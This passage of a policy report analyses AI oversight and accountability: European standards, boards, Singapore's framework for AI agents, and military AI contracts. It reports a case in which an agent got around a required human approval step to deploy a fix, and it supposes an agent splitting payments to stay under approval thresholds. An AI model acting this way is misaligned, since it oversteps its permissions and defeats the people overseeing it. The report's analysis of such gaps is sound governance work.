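A nearby heading, on the "technical infeasibility" of real-time human intervention, could work in the opposite direction. Some systems act too fast for a person to intervene. The provider could then build in automatic limits, delay the system's actions or decide not to sell it for that use. A weaker rule would let the provider document the difficulty and rely on later review. If a standard with the weaker rule were cited in the Official Journal, a system that no human could stop in time could be presumed compliant.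 This clause probably deserves more scrutiny than the definitions.

The drafters do intend some testing, since one clause covers testing for automation bias and a separate clause covers making people aware of it. This partly addresses Laux and Ruschemeier's argument that a warning in the manual is not enough. Another clause covers overload and conflict, which matters for a recruiter with six hundred applicants a day. But a test also needs a pass mark, so the lack of concrete standards that Langer and colleagues warned about remains a problem.

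The draft is primarily for providers, the organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, the British entry for the same draft. It has clauses on measures that a provider leaves to the deployer, including limits on the remaining risk, but the supermarket chain still has to give the recruiter the authority to halt the filter.

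Companies should not confuse this draft with 42001, which is now a European standard as well. SIST's *Information technology* (2026) records the standard's publication in Slovenia in May 2026. A European standard creates the presumption of conformity only if it is cited in the Official Journal. A supplier that advertises a "European AI standard" may therefore have a well-run management system without offering any particular evidence that anyone can stop its product.

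### Process controls and the board

For company boards, "oversight" has yet another meaning. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft on technology risk in general, recommends that risk management receive "appropriate oversight and resources from senior leadership". Oversight here means attention from an organisation's leaders, most of whom will never see a system's output. They depend on reports from below, which often describe controls in the 42001 sense: how many staff completed the training, how many systems are on the register, and how many audits are overdue.

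Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, argues that such process controls are necessary but not enough for a board to do its job. A system can keep its approval and its place on the risk register while its role changes. A tool bought to summarise documents may start to rank them, or staff may come to treat a recommendation as the decision. A supplier's routine update can also change a system's behaviour without prompting a new review. The directors then answer for a system that no longer does what they reviewed, so their accountability is mainly formal.

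Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", in which the company periodically checks that the system still influences the same decision and carries the same risk as when the board approved it. Important updates, a change of supplier or a new connection to other software could reopen the approval. ISO 42001 already requires monitoring, internal audits and regular management reviews, and this check would fit into any of them, but the company would have to know that something had changed. The bank installed its update as maintenance, and every form on file was still correct.

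Somebody must also decide which updates count as "important", probably before the results are in. A board cannot reapprove a system every fortnight, but it could set a limit in advance, such as a ten-percentage-point rise in refusals for any group of applicants, and have the analyst report directly when the program exceeds it. Erpenbach presents no data on how often systems drift in this way, but the proposal takes little enough effort to try without them.

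AI agents could make the drift harder to spot. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) observes that companies have traditionally built their rules into software, through approval steps, permissions and audit logs. With an agent, an employee may instead type an instruction about which insurance claims to escalate. The rule then has no owner, version history or test record. The paper calls the accumulated work of finding and checking such rules "rule debt". An auditor could confirm that the approval software works correctly while the agent settles claims according to an employee's typed instruction.

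The paper also argues that a company often remains responsible for work it hands to others. It can easily give a task to an outside agent, but may still have to keep the evidence, review the work and sign off on it, because it must defend the result. The paper is theoretical, with worked illustrations, so it explains how the gap could arise but doesn't measure how common it is.

### Should a process standard assign blame?

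Standards bodies and auditors can reasonably reply to the complaint about missing forums that a process standard is not meant to assign blame. ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations of any size and type, in countries with very different courts and regulators, and neither ISO nor NIST can fine organisations. Staff would probably also tell an auditor less if the auditor were looking for someone to blame.

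This reply is sufficient where another text supplies the forum and the consequence. Once the high-risk duties of the AI Act apply, the bank will have to answer to a public authority that can fine it. The standard is then useful for ensuring that logs, test results and assigned roles exist when the authority asks for them, and having those records puts the head of lending in a much better position. A contract between companies can also provide a forum and a consequence if it gives the customer a right to question the supplier and a remedy for bad answers.

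The reply is insufficient where no such text exists. If a company uses AI in a way that no specific law covers and tells its customers it is accountable because it follows the NIST framework, it has described little more than its internal organisation. Harmed customers may still have a claim under general law, but the framework does not give them anyone to ask for an explanation.

The reply also doesn't excuse the lack of a tested stop. A fire safety standard can require evacuation drills without settling who would be to blame for a fire, and a management standard could likewise require a company to rehearse switching off its AI. Until one does, a customer can ask a certified supplier when it last rehearsed a shutdown and how many minutes it took.

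## Singapore's framework for AI agents

The NIST and ISO texts cover AI systems of every kind. Singapore has written guidance specifically for AI agents, which may search files, update a database and make a payment in the course of one task. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. The government launched it in Davos in January 2026, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its four parts ask them to:

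- assess the risks and limit them in advance;
- make humans meaningfully accountable;
- put technical controls and processes in place;
- enable users to act responsibly.

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, which fit only loosely with the usual talk of loops.

| IMDA's level | What the human does | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | In the loop |
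| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over or pause the agent at any time | In the loop for those steps, on the loop for the rest |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, such as deleting a database, or steps in after failures | In the loop for those steps |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, though someone may audit the actions later | Neither, unless the observer can stop the agent |

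### One approval step under three labels

The framework's main human safeguard is the checkpoint, where an agent must wait for a person's approval before it continues. IMDA first lists human approvals among an agent's "controls", along with access limits and automatic guardrails. It later presents checkpoints as a way to achieve "meaningful human oversight", in a chapter headed "Make humans meaningfully accountable". Control, oversight and accountability would each require something different if taken literally.

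| Label | What it would require | What the framework offers |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The agent cannot act without approval, and a refusal stops it | Advice to build approval into the system and to block actions when nobody can approve them |
| Oversight | Someone sees enough of the agent's conduct to judge it | Clear approval requests, training, monitoring and audits |
| Accountability | Someone must explain their decisions to a forum that can impose consequences | Assigned roles and a contact point for users, but no consequence |

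An approval step gives control only if it still works when the approver is away. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper based on meetings of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, describes an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software but needed permission from the head of engineering to put the fix into live use. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way around the approval step. The framework addresses this weakness by recommending limits built into the system over instructions that an agent may ignore. But its definition of human approvals also includes requirements to "review" actions, and a review done after an action cannot prevent it.

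Oversight requires a wider view than an approver normally has. Suppose a company requires approval for payments above $5,000, and its agent pays a dubious supplier in ten instalments of $4,000. The approver never receives a request. An employee who reads the payment logs could notice the pattern, and is therefore closer to being an overseer than the approver is. IMDA also recommends automated monitoring, which could raise an alert in such a case.

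Accountability is the worst fit, because approval comes before the action and accountability, as Bovens defines it, concerns past conduct. The government nevertheless treats checkpoints as the way to achieve it. In May 2026 the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked the Ministry of Digital Development and Information how it would ensure "meaningful human accountability" for agents that deal with the public. MDDI (2026) replied that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and should therefore identify checkpoints, which are a form of control. It also recommended telling users that they are dealing with an agent, which is transparency rather than accountability.

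Lim also asked what would lead the government to replace the voluntary code with enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The ministry said it would keep monitoring how those sectors use agents, but did not say what would prompt the change. In August another MP, Cai Yinzhou, asked what standard of care applies to organisations whose agents act without human review of each decision. MDDI (2026) referred to the framework, "designated oversight roles" and meaningful human accountability, but did not specify a standard.

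People who use agents also mean different things by control. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) covers 698 discussion threads from the first days of two Reddit communities, in January and February 2026. One community discussed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run as a personal assistant. The other discussed Moltbook, a social network where agents post and humans mostly watch. Software grouped the words in the threads into three topics, and an analyst assigned each topic a theme. Human control accounted for about 55% of the OpenClaw discussion and 20% of the Moltbook discussion.

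For OpenClaw users, control meant permissions, limits on what an agent could do and ways to undo its mistakes. Moltbook users worried more about who was behind an agent and who was responsible for what it posted. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that the two groups used the term "human control" to mean different things.

The study gives fairly strong evidence that the communities had different concerns. Its evidence that they used the same phrase differently is weaker, because the analyst named the theme and the ten most typical words of each shared topic don't include "control", "approval" or "oversight". The study also covers only a few days of active discussion on one website. Even so, the two concerns need different remedies. A permission setting can stop an agent from deleting files, but it doesn't show readers whose agent wrote a post.

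### Who "remains accountable"?

According to IMDA, organisations "remain accountable" for what their agents do, and so do "the humans who oversee them". This puts a company and its employee in the same position, although they have very different powers. The company may have to answer to customers, a regulator or a court, while the employee normally answers to the company.

For example, an employee might review payments that a purchasing agent proposes. IMDA recommends that each request be short and clear, with helpful information such as a risk or confidence score, instead of long logs or raw data. The employee can approve or reject the request, and in more complex cases may be able to edit the agent's plan. But senior managers decide what the agent may be used for and which data it can access, and the product team designs it. The employee usually can't change those decisions or the design,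 or reduce the number of requests.

Suppose the supplier's bank account changed yesterday and the request doesn't mention it. The employee approves the payment and the money goes to a fraudster. The product team could have prevented this by adding one line to the request, and the employee had little reason to look further. If "the humans who oversee them" means whoever approved the payment, the company can discipline the person who had the least power to prevent the loss.

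IMDA suggests requiring a written justification for high-risk approvals. This would record the employee's reasons, which is the start of an account. To be fair to the employee, the record should also show what the request contained.

A case study from the accounting firm PwC in Singapore divides the work more carefully. PwC uses three coordinated agents to draft research and analysis for internal reports. The case study calls its division of roles an allocation of "operating accountability", though most of the roles are responsibilities in the sense of tasks:

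- The use case owner confirms that the application suits its purpose and has appropriate human oversight, and "remains accountable" for its responsible use.
- The technology risk team helps to assess risks and advises on controls.
- The developers, called the AI Factory, build the application, watch for changes in the underlying model and manage updates.
- End users and subject specialists check and correct each draft, and approve it before anyone relies on it.

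The reviewers have real control over the drafts because a draft does nothing until somebody uses it, and they can rewrite a bad paragraph themselves. Putting one team in charge of updates is sensible, since an unexamined update caused the bank's trouble with the self-employed. But the case study doesn't specify whether the use case owner can suspend the application, who may question the owner or what happens if the answers are poor. PwC may settle these points in its wider governance rules, but a company that copied only the published roles would have to settle them itself.

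The word "remain" also implies that the law already settles who answers for an agent. Most of the working group behind IMDA's discussion paper thought that contract law and negligence could deal with many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. But contracts don't usually help outsiders harmed by an agent. An outsider who sues for negligence must prove who was careless and that this caused the loss, which is difficult and expensive when several companies supplied parts of the system. Singapore's product liability rules are narrow and don't cover losses caused by AI, unlike the EU's new directive.

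Unexpected behaviour does not necessarily defeat a claim. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the type of harm, and the exact way it came about matters less. A company that runs a trading agent might not foresee that the agent would steal from other users' accounts, but it could foresee financial losses. Some members of the group went further and argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who deploys one has accepted that risk. But if an agent causes an unforeseeable type of harm, nobody may be liable. The group left that question for further study.

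### Two thousand approvals a day

An approver also needs time. Suppose a company's agents send 2,000 approval requests a day, and each takes a person two minutes to check. That is about 67 hours of work a day, so the company would need nine people working eight-hour shifts and doing nothing else. One person working a single shift would have about 14 seconds per request.

IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". It warns that constant approval requests can cause alert fatigue and automation bias, which the EU AI Act also names. It therefore recommends requiring approval only for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions.

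Dayos, a software company, uses an agent for internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

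If the company in the illustration had the same mix, 600 requests a day would need approval, which would take 20 hours at two minutes each. But these would be the harder requests. If an engineer needed ten minutes to check each diagnosis, the total would be 100 hours, more than it took to check every request at two minutes each. Sorting requests by risk makes better use of reviewers, but it may not reduce the number needed as much as a manager would hope.

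Companies can also reduce the number of approvals by letting one approval cover later actions. In Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session by default, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project or command. CodeBuddy prompts the engineer again if a later command looks suspicious. This spares engineers many pointless clicks, but they may never see most of the actions their original approval covers, so it would be misleading to say afterwards that a human had approved each one.

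IMDA recommends auditing human approvers to check whether their reviews are still effective. A company should track how often approvers override the agent and how quickly they respond, since few overrides or very short response times may indicate rubber-stamping. This is one of the best parts of the framework, because many texts require human review without addressing whether it works.

However, a careful reviewer and a careless one can both have a low override rate. If only two of the 2,000 requests are bad, a perfect reviewer rejects 0.1% of the requests, and one who approves everything without reading it rejects none. Response times are more informative in this case, because nobody can do a two-minute check in 14 seconds. Planted errors, like those the bank could put in its loan files, would be more informative still.

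IMDA also suggests looking for "outlier" humans whose decisions differ greatly from the norm, because their oversight may be compromised. But if eight of nine reviewers approve everything without reading it, the outlier is the one who reads the requests. An auditor should therefore look at what the outlier rejected before deciding who needs retraining. Short response times may also be the fault of a manager who assigned 2,000 requests to one person, so the audit should cover staffing as well as the reviewers.

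### Limits that don't depend on an approver

The framework is strongest where it reduces the need for human attention. IMDA would rather make a forbidden action impossible, by withholding access to a tool, than instruct the agent not to use it. It advises giving each agent only the tools and data its task requires, and preparing ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline. GovTech, the government's technology agency, lets its programmers run coding agents in sandboxes, closed environments where the agents can run some commands without constantly asking for approval.

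Terminal 3, a data privacy company, applies hard limits to a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises the agent to use certain employee records and sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against those limits and blocks anything outside them. The director makes one considered decision a month instead of approving hundreds of payments. An error within the limits, such as a small overpayment to one employee, can still get through, so someone has to check the results.

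IMDA also wants companies to test these limits. Its advice on OpenClaw includes attempting forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions work, which is closer to a rehearsed stop than anything in ISO's list of reference controls. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA added a starter kit for testing agents in October 2026. The framework's company case studies are less useful as evidence of safety, because they mostly describe the measures companies put in place and rarely measure how many errors these prevented.

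### An identity for every agent

A company can't hold anyone to account for an agent's action if it doesn't know which agent acted or on whose behalf. IMDA therefore recommends giving each agent a unique, verifiable identity and tracking these identities and their permissions in a central system. The records should show whether an agent acted independently or for a particular person. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

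The framework ties each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a "supervising agent". The last option is a weakness because a supervising agent can't be held accountable, and the chain of accountability has to end with a person or an organisation. A department is better, but someone in it still has to respond when the agent goes wrong. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly when an agent serves several people with different permissions or creates other agents to do parts of its work.

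In Parliament on 4 November 2026, the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry where others could verify an agent's identity and mandate. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, replied that "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." Lau also said that people will trust an agent only if they know its identity, the limits of its authority and who answers for it.

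GovTech is building an internal registry of the agents that public agencies use and the officers responsible for them. The central bank is working with financial institutions and AI firms to develop a system that verifies an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. The government has not committed to a national registry, but will consider whether one is eventually needed.

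A registry would identify who is responsible for an agent, but any penalty would have to come from other rules, much as a number plate identifies a car's owner but traffic law provides for the fine. Singapore says that existing rules already apply to agents and that it is reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). A registry could also list who can suspend each agent at short notice and where people it has harmed can complain, since the officer responsible for the agent may not be the right person for either job.

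## Human control and human responsibility in military AI

Singapore's government wants a person or an organisation to answer for whatever an AI agent does. Armed forces make a similar promise about weapons, described by two older terms. The United States asks people to exercise "judgment" over the use of force, while campaigners and many other governments ask for "meaningful human control". In 2026 a third term, "human responsibility", became part of a dispute between the US military and two AI companies.

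### Judgment in the US directive

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version used the same phrase, which CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for failing to clear up ambiguities in the older text.

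American officials deliberately avoided the word "control". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that they thought it misleading and too restrictive, because it could imply that a weapon needs constant human input. The US delegation to a UN expert group gave the example of an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike a machine recommends. This operator may have meaningful control over every aspect of the weapon but exercises little judgment. The bank's loan officer, who has 72 seconds for each refusal, is in much the same position.

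The argument is good, but people can exercise judgment long before a weapon fires. Suppose a commander releases a drone to destroy any radar of a certain model in a valley during the next two hours. Under the directive, the drone is an autonomous weapon because it selects its own targets once activated. The commander exercises judgment in choosing the valley, the period and the type of radar. If refugees stop beside one of the radars ninety minutes later, that judgment is out of date, and only someone who can see the refugees and call off the drone has control.

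The directive does require some control, though it uses other terms. Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop the attack or request further input from the operator. The directive also adopts a principle that the military should be able to switch off AI that behaves in unintended ways.

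However, it doesn't require an operator who can stop every attack in time. It has a separate category for "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The department can also field autonomous weapons without such supervision. Three senior officials must normally approve them before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

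### Meaningful human control

In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the same UN expert group, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Other governments mix the terms. Britain calls for "appropriate human oversight" in its rules for military AI, but in a related policy it promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles combine judgment with "clear human responsibility".

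The best-known attempt to define the campaigners' phrase is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It sets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If the commander's reasons include sparing civilians, the drone must act differently once the refugees arrive. It fails this condition if it can't tell refugees from a radar crew, even if an operator is watching it on a screen, but it could pass without anybody pressing a button if it reliably holds its fire once they arrive.

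Tracing requires at least one person, among those who designed the system or use it, who meets two requirements:

- they understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have;
- they understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them morally responsible for those effects.

It would not be enough for a commander to have signed for the drone without ever learning how it chooses targets, or for an engineer to know the software thoroughly but have no reason to expect blame for a strike.

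Tracing therefore builds accountability into the definition of control. This is valuable because an army can't satisfy the definition by appointing a scapegoat who doesn't understand the weapon. But someone who hears that a drone is "under meaningful human control" can no longer tell whether anyone can stop it, because a system could meet both conditions and still be impossible to recall after launch. The accountability is also incomplete, since tracing requires a person who could fairly be blamed but doesn't require a court or superior to question that person. Santoni de Sio later worked with Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues on a layered framework that treats control and accountability separately.

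### Anthropic's refusal

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Hegseth's department has used the name Department of War since September 2025.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, would not agree. Glover (2026) reports in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* that Anthropic wanted the contract to explicitly ban mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, whether or not the government considered those uses legal. Anthropic accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but objected that today's models are too unreliable to power them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. It also argued that proper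 oversight and guardrails for these weapons do not yet exist.

The government replied that private companies have no right to dictate how it conducts national security operations. On 27 February it designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label it normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. President Trump told federal agencies the same day to stop using the company's technology, and Anthropic later sued.

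The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. The government's argument was about accountability, since the military answers to Congress, the courts and ultimately the voters, while Anthropic's executives answer to none of them for how a war is fought. Anthropic was concerned with what happens before a strike, because questioning people afterwards can't make an unreliable model reliable. A supplier that declines to sell a product for one purpose is not commanding troops, but if the military came to depend on Claude, a ban that Anthropic interpreted and enforced would give the company some power over operations.

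### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of the designation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has named "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems" among the company's most important safety principles, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company also lists three "red lines", one of which rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The red line has no exceptions, but the contract language published alongside it does:

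1. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", in keeping with "applicable law", the needs of its operations and "well-established safety and oversight protocols".
2. The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
3. It will not take over other high-stakes decisions that require a human decision-maker's approval under the same authorities.
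4. Under Directive 3000.09, "dtd 25 January 2023", AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous testing before use.

The opening clause mainly grants permission. In their commentary on the published text, *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), Howard and Versweyveld describe the "oversight protocols" as its vaguest part. They say that no well-established protocols exist, which seems too strong, since the directive itself provides for senior review. Their better point is that the military could write the protocols itself. The clause also doesn't specify who would do the overseeing or whether they could stop anything.

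The weapons clause depends on two expressions, "independently" and "requires human control". A model that ranks targets for an officer, who approves one every few seconds, is arguably not directing a weapon independently. The clause on other high-stakes decisions is clearer, because approval by a human decision-maker means a human in the loop, but it applies only where another rule requires that approval.

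The testing clause concerns whether a weapon performs as intended. A weapon could pass every test and be unstoppable once launched.

On 2 March, after public criticism, the parties added language barring the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people with commercially bought data. The word "intentionally" leaves some room for argument, but the addition describes the forbidden conduct directly. OpenAI announced no similar addition for weapons, where the limit still depends on what another text requires.

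### What does "requires human control" cover?

The directive requires appropriate human judgment, and the phrase "human control" does not appear in its policy or definitions. The closest expression is "operator control", which appears only in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, where the operator must keep control over the selection of targets. But the contract's condition concerns autonomous weapons, which by definition select targets without an operator, so the definition, read literally, does not cover them.

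A court would probably try to give the clause some effect, and there are at least three ways to do so.

| Reading of "requires human control" | What the clause would bar |
|---|---|
| A rule must use those words or close equivalents | Very little, perhaps only decisions to use nuclear weapons, over which Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control |
| A rule must require that an operator can intervene | Letting the model override or bypass the operator's means of stopping a weapon |
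| "Control" is a loose word for "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Directing a weapon in breach of the directive, which the department's own policy already forbids |

Under all three readings, the model could direct the radar-hunting drone once the three officials had approved it. The loose reading is probably closest to what the negotiators had in mind, but it would let the department decide what level of judgment is appropriate.

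Altman's "human responsibility" doesn't guarantee human control either. A commander can accept responsibility for a strike after it has happened, when it is too late to control it. Glover similarly suggests that human responsibility could mean accountability after the fact, whereas Anthropic's demand for oversight implies human involvement before or during a decision to use lethal force. Altman's principle would require much more if "responsibility" meant a duty to take care beforehand, but the phrase alone doesn't specify that.

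*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how a person who did have control accepted responsibility. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long battle in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, and Ramos authorised fire. It hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately accepted responsibility, telling the commander that the decision had been his own.

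Both parts of that statement were true. If an autonomous weapon had picked the location, an officer could still have accepted responsibility but could have explained much less, and the commander could have learned little from asking. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, and objects only to letting it make the decision in close ground combat.

### OpenAI's reply

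OpenAI argues that its critics have focused on the contract and overlooked the technology. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, wrote that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway". By her account, the department let the company build its models however it wanted and refuse any requests it chose, and asked only that the company not govern military operations through usage policies. OpenAI relies on five protections.

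OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI argues that this prevents their use in fully autonomous weapons, which in its view would need a model on board. The restriction does rule out some uses, but a source quoted by The Verge, whose account Glover repeats, said that much of the work of identifying and tracking targets takes place in the cloud. For example, a cloud model could choose which radars to target, and simpler software could fly the drone to them. The directive might not apply to the cloud model, because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider definition that would treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system.

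OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety measures, including classifiers, which are smaller models that check what the main model is doing and can block it. OpenAI says these measures let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. They give it control over the model's output before any harm occurs, but that control is limited by the information available to the classifier. According to The Verge's source, as reported by Transformer, a classifier could not confirm that a human had reviewed a target before a strike, and OpenAI could not use one to block an action that the government considers legal. The second claim conflicts with Mulligan's account, and the published excerpts don't settle which is right.

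OpenAI engineers with security clearances will help the government use the models, and the company's safety researchers will be "in the loop". OpenAI does not describe any step that would need their approval, so they seem closer to overseers who can report a problem to the company than to humans in the loop. Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions".

**Termination.** OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. The power to impose this consequence makes the company a forum of a sort, but it would first have to find out about a classified breach. Termination also comes after the breach and does nothing for the people already harmed.

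OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that its systems must still meet current standards even if the government later relaxes them.

Together, the technical protections may well restrain the military more than a written ban would. Anthropic's proposed ban would have made a breach easier to recognise, but the company would still have needed a way to detect one. OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on prevention because the company can block requests, but its contract permits many of the requests it might want to block.

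### Can a contract fix current policy?

Howard and Versweyveld reject the claim that the contract preserves today's rules. When asked online, Mulligan said that OpenAI intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld answer that American courts read such phrases to mean the law at the time of performance, citing more than a century of Supreme Court decisions.

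In one of these, a railway had given a couple named Mottley free lifetime passes in 1871 to settle their injury claims. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Court refused to enforce the agreement. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had contracts requiring them to comply with "all applicable statutes", which the Court read to include statutes passed later. Parties who want to fix the law at a particular date normally write an explicit "freezing clause", and the published excerpts contain none. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that such a clause would bind the US government anyway.

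The cases are less decisive for the weapons clause than for the phrase "all lawful purposes", because they concern acts of legislatures, which a contract can't prevent, while the directive is the department's own policy. A buyer can promise to follow a particular edition of a document, as a builder might promise to follow the 2020 edition of a fire code. Even in *Winstar*, where the new statute stood, the government was liable for breaking its earlier promises. A well-drafted clause might have given OpenAI a similar claim, or at least a clear right to leave, if the department relaxed its policy.

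The wording is a bigger problem for OpenAI than the case law. The directive's date appears only in the testing clause, which Howard and Versweyveld read as describing existing policy, not creating a new obligation. The weapons clause refers to "Department policy" with no date. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, pointed out that the department can change its own policies at any time. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, also thought that the contract permits all lawful use and that the rest has little effect. None of them had the full contract, which might contain stronger terms.

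Even if OpenAI won this point completely, it would gain little, because it would only have fixed in place the 2023 directive, which requires human judgment.

### The directive and the dispute since June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which affects both the directive and the companies. It gives the department 90 days to update the directive and requires an annual review after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up the use of new weapons, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

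The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department had issued the update by early December. If Howard and Versweyveld are right, the update also matters for OpenAI, because the meaning of the weapons clause changes with the policy. Even with no change to the contract, the clause would become stronger if a new directive required "human control" and weaker if it dropped "human judgment".

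The memorandum defines controllability well, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". This definition connects monitoring with corrective action, which the word "judgment" does not. The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval.

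This requirement is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reply. A new classifier that blocked certain targeting requests could count as a material modification, and termination would prevent use. Routine updates could continue with the government's approval, but a safeguard is much weaker if the party it restrains must approve it. The rule has a democratic rationale, since it removes a veto from people who do not answer to the public, but it also leaves nobody outside the government able to stop the system.

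Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are possible. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, describe this rule as largely a response to the legal battle with Anthropic. They also note that accountability for AI lies within the chain of command and not with external regulators. A superior officer is a forum in Bovens's sense and can impose severe consequences. But the superior may also have ordered the weapon's use, and people harmed by a strike have no place in the chain of command.

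Congress may add more terms. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, use another term, saying that Senator Mark Kelly's contribution aims to ensure that humans retain "authority". The draft's practical requirements are much clearer than these terms. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected their targets. The draft would also ban the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon.

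| | Who can see | Who can stop it in time | Who must answer, to whom, with what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Trained operators, from feedback on the weapon's status | Operators of supervised weapons; not guaranteed for others | Personnel "remaining responsible", under military rules outside the directive |
| OpenAI's contract and safeguards | OpenAI, as far as its cloud systems show | OpenAI can block a request but cannot recall a weapon | The department, to OpenAI, which can end the contract |
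| Senate committee's draft | Operators, from monitoring data | Operators, by ending the attack or taking manual control | Commanders and operators, with records to question them from, but no new forum reported |

The bill was still before Congress in early December, while the Pentagon was moving ahead with the weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and robots is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned systems quickly and cheaply, and the published wording contains nothing about judgment, control or responsibility. The officials in charge wrote that the defense secretary can delegate existing powers to the command if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. The stop mechanisms in the Senate draft have no such fallback,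 so unless the updated directive includes them, the command could start work under the 2023 wording or something looser.

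## Safety policies of frontier AI developers and the laws on them

OpenAI answered critics of its military contract by pointing to safeguards that it designs and runs itself. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, also rely on their own judgment to decide whether a new model is safe enough to train or release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a policy for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or AI that speeds up its own development. These policies began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have since built on them.

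### Who decides under the company policies

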